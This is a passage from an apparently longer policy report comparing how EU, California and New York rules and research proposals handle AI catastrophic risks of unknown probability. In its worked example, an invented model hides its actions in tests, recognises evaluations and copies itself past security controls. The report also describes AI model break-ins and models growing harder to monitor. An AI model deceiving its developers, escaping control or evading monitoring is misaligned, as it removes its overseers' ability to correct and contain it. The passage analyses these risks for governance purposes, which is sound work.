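Koessler and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, doubt that companies can currently apply risk thresholds reliably. Their main difference from the Forum is that they still want companies to write down a risk threshold, as one consideration among several.

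The usual objection to estimating these probabilities is that a number looks more certain than the evidence behind it. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could use the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". A firm limit on estimated risk would make this more tempting, since a slightly lower estimate could allow a profitable release. They suggest giving each step of a scenario to different assessors, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate, and having regulators check the estimates.

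Publishing a range instead of a single number helps, but the width of the range also depends on assumptions. Suppose a risk is the product of five factors, and each could be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical calculation gives a range of about 12 times higher or lower. So an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will publish a range that is far too narrow. SaferAI's method partly guards against this by taking each draw from a single expert, but it can't correct for a mistake that all the experts share.

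It also handles extreme outcomes poorly. The experts estimate how uncertain they are about the average damage, not how bad the worst attacks could be. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the total harm when a few rare attacks cause most of it, and they recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. This limitation matters more for catastrophic risks, where extreme outcomes are the main concern, than for ordinary cybercrime.

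The weaknesses of numerical estimates don't make verbal thresholds such as "significantly help" more accurate, and a company can change how it interprets those thresholds without anyone noticing. The stronger objection to numbers is that a company might rely on them alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers can give such guarantees for systems they designed part by part, but AI developers mostly can't, because a model's inner workings are produced by training and nobody fully understands them. An AI company that adopted aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would still lack much of the engineering that makes the limit credible.

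### What can be measured

The limitations that SaferAI and the Berkeley researchers describe suggest a rough division between what a company can measure and what it still has to judge.

| Input | What people can measure | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Scores on benchmarks and results from expert testers | How much more a determined attacker could get out of the model |
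| Uplift | Trials that compare people with and without AI | Whether the result applies to real attackers, especially states |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Reported incidents, for common crimes | Unreported failures, and people whom AI would newly tempt |
| Damage per attack | Ransoms, repair costs and other recorded losses | Rare attacks far worse than any on record |
| Safeguards | How often testers get past them | How attackers will adapt |
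| Missing scenarios | Almost nothing | How much risk they add |
| The acceptable level of risk | What other industries accept | Whether AI's benefits justify the same level, or a different one |

More research can move some of these inputs from the third column to the second. The laboratory trial with 153 novices partly did so for biological risk. But no realistic trial could test some attacks. Murray and colleagues give the example of a leading state's spies, whom nobody can recruit for an experiment comparing how they perform with and without AI.

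Unlike the other rows, the last one can't be settled with better data. Jackson and colleagues describe defining intolerable risk as a societal challenge rather than a statistical one, and point out that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little say in the decisions that expose them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the limit, since a company that sets its own is deciding how much danger other people must accept.

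## What European and US rules require when likelihood is unknown

The European Union, California and New York have not set a maximum acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe and leave that decision to the companies. The EU rules require a company to conclude that a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, while the state laws mainly require a company to publish its methods and follow them.

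### Risk in the EU's AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is hard to apply to a danger whose probability nobody can estimate. Companies could never finish an assessment that required a reliable probability for every danger, but letting them leave out dangers without one would allow them to ignore some of the worst.

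The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives the details. The Code is voluntary, so companies must comply with the Act either by signing and following the Code or in some other way.

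In the chapter's preamble, signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The preamble concludes from this only that companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The principle can therefore lead a company to identify a risk, but it does not determine what the company must do about it. This is close to the weak form of the principle in the Rio Declaration.

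### The acceptance test

A signatory goes through six steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also looks for others, and writes scenarios for each risk.
2. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and works out how the harm could happen. The tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour.
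3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
4. It compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined in advance.
5. It applies a safety margin.
6. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

An unknown probability doesn't stop the process at the third step, because the company can give its estimate in words. It may give a range of percentages for the probability and a range in euros for the damage, or it may describe the harm as "unlikely" and its severity as "high". It must give some estimate, but the estimate doesn't have to be verifiable.

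The fourth step depends less on probability. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A company may add risk estimates to its tiers but does not have to. It can therefore base its acceptance test largely on capability thresholds, even though the Act defines risk by probability and severity.

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests understate its abilities, and that people get around the safeguards. The chapter gives no figure for the margin, just as Google DeepMind gives none for its warning thresholds. But each company must explain its margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

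### One model, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model to run computer systems for weeks without supervision. In tests, the model has sometimes hidden what it did. Experts agree that such a model could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe, but their estimates of the yearly chance of this range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

Loss of control is one of the four compulsory risks, so the company cannot drop it as speculative. The company writes a scenario in which the model copies itself to an outside server and keeps operating. It rates the likelihood as "very unlikely" and the severity as "extreme". The optimists and pessimists on its staff can all accept those ratings, even though their probability estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

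The company tests whether the model can copy itself past security controls, and it has decided in advance that a 50% success rate would be unacceptable. The model succeeds in 20% of attempts. The company adds 10 percentage points for later improvement and 15 for ability the test may have missed. The total is 45%, so the company judges the risk acceptable.

A colleague points out that the model often recognises tests, and argues for adding 25 points instead of 15. That brings the total to 55%, above the company's 50% limit, so the company cannot go ahead. The decision now depends on how far the test understates the model's ability, which testers can investigate, instead of on the probability of a catastrophe. This is an improvement, but the company still chose the 50% limit by judgement.

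If a risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In this case, it might allow the model to run only on machines without internet access and then retest it. This default is stricter than the default in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which by itself called only for stronger safeguards.

However, the company applies this test to itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose how much risk is acceptable, but must define their criteria beforehand so that they can't adjust them just before a release. This constrains companies, though they can still revise their frameworks. The invented company could raise its line from 50% to 60% in spring and release the model in summer, but it would have to record its reasons and show the AI Office the new version within five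 business days.

The company also sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that conclusion. Those developments work like the signposts in an adaptive plan. The invented company might list new evidence that its model recognises when it is being tested, and would have to update the report if such evidence appeared.

The rules are looser for dangers outside the four compulsory risks. If a company's staff worry that banks across Europe will come to rely on its model and all make the same mistake at once, the company decides for itself whether this is a systemic risk. If it decides that it is, and measurable tiers don't suit the risk, it may use other criteria. This still requires more than OpenAI's framework does for its Research Categories, which have no thresholds. But if the company never identifies the danger,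 none of the later steps apply.

### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

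In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, including how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, companies need wider safety margins.

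Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Officially, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

An investigation might fail because the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. If it doesn't, the EU has a serious gap in its protection against loss of control, because a model could escape before its developer offers it for sale. The Code also covers development, but it is voluntary and cannot give the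 Commission powers that the Act does not.

The Commission also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. Uuk also describes an open letter, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. In the invented case, an official could read that the company had allowed 15 points for missed ability, but would need access to the model and a skilled team to find out whether 25 was more realistic.

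### California's SB 53

The main US law in force is California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, and review both before deploying a model. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

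SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
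- evading the control of its developer or user.

#### "Foreseeable" and "material"

The law defines neither word. In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. A biological attack by a novice with a model's help is foreseeable, since companies describe it in their own policies. A kind of catastrophe that nobody has described is probably not foreseeable.

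The word "material" in SB 53 may still make probability relevant. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. California's courts need not read SB 53 the same way, but if they did, a very large harm could be material even at a low probability. Anthropic's August estimate for novel weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. A court could well find the risk material anywhere in that range, in which case a company would gain little by arguing that nobody knows the exact figure.

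An earlier version of New York's bill had a narrower liability standard, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That wording could have excluded risks of unknown likelihood, because it is hard to show that harm is a probable consequence if nobody can estimate its probability.

#### Disclosure without a limit

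SB 53 sets no acceptable level of risk. Its opening findings refer to "reasonable precaution" and "due care", but its duties mostly require companies to publish, report and follow their own frameworks. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that it cannot show to be safe, and another promises to withhold a model only after finding strong evidence of danger. Both can comply, but if their next models give the same ambiguous test results, only the first company would break the law by releasing its model.

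California's law makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue up to $1.5 billion.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception matters for ratings such as "very low", which may turn out to be wrong without anyone having lied, as Anthropic's February rating for known weapons did. To apply the exception to that rating, a court would have to decide whether the company should have noticed the gap in its filters.

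*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the emphasis on disclosure. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. Sunstein's argument for making sacrifices to keep options open supports this approach, provided that the evidence arrives before the harm does.

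Near misses are some of the best evidence available about dangers that have never caused a catastrophe, but SB 53's duty to report incidents is poorly suited to capturing them. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if it fit the fourth kind. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

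#### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

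According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance. Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on what a company has promised in a framework. If the claim succeeds, a court could decide how much care an AI developer owes the public, which the legislature left open.

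### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer could not have met that standard just by publishing its methods. But the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable, so courts would have had to decide that for harms with no track record.

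Governor Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, which meant replacing its limit on risk with a duty to disclose. The two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way and require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

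Unlike California, New York will have a new office within its financial regulator to oversee its law. The regulator can write further rules, so it might eventually ask companies for more detail about uncertain risks. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

All the state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

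### The Berkeley thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed firmer limits before any of the US laws had passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, with margins of safety for errors in estimating the risk and in reducing it. It also recommends comparing a model with a suitable base case, such as what people could do without the model, to distinguish a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.

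Raman and colleagues expect estimates for rare or novel catastrophes to produce "a very broad plausible range" rather than a clear line. They still want companies and governments to set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, and they advise erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. They also favour "affirmative safety", which requires developers to provide evidence that their models stay within the limits.

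Under these principles, the invented company could not justify releasing its model by pointing out that estimates of the risk ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred. It would have to show that the risk was tolerable even with a margin for error. This is more precautionary than SB 53 and close to the EU's Code, except that many groups would deliberate and set the limits together, instead of the company setting them alone.

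The proposal also covers discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption. Data already exist on some of these harms, so regulators could estimate them directly and would have less reason to err on the side of safety. Sunstein's objection also applies to the advice to err on the side of safety, because withholding a model can do harm too. Raman and colleagues offer their thresholds as a starting point and leave the final choice to developers and regulators.

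### Amodei's outline for a federal law

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that a law on frontier AI include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary training delay that month was a first step in this direction.

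Amodei argues that AI development has no fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This view fits a law that regulates conduct instead of capping a probability. For example, a 60-day wait applies however likely a catastrophe is.

A speed limit would also make capability thresholds work better, because companies would have more time between a warning and the danger. But a waiting period helps only if people use it to learn something or strengthen their safeguards. An official who could block risky training would still have to decide which training was risky.

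Amodei also runs one of the companies the law would regulate. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the industry it was supposed to control. Outside testing and embedded evaluators would reduce the need to trust companies' own accounts, but large companies might be able to afford them more easily than small ones.

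### Who has to prove what

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do before release | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Conclude that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and justify this | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow its own framework, and summarise its risk assessments | California's attorney general, in court |
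| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as under SB 53 | New York's financial regulator |
| Berkeley proposal | Not law | Show that the risks are below an intolerable level, with a margin | Regulators, if they adopt it |
| Amodei's outline | Not law | Assess the risks and accept outside testing | The government, which could also block training |

The burden of proof matters when test results are ambiguous, as they were for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Under the EU's Code, Anthropic would have had to explain why the remaining biological risk was acceptable even though a trial could not rule out the danger. The AI Office could have questioned that explanation without first proving that the model was dangerous.

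Under SB 53, whether Anthropic could legally release the model without stronger safeguards would have depended on the company's own policy. Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so such a release could have broken the law. Anthropic promises less in version 3.4. If it released a similar model today with weaker safeguards, California would have to show that it had broken some other promise or misled the public.
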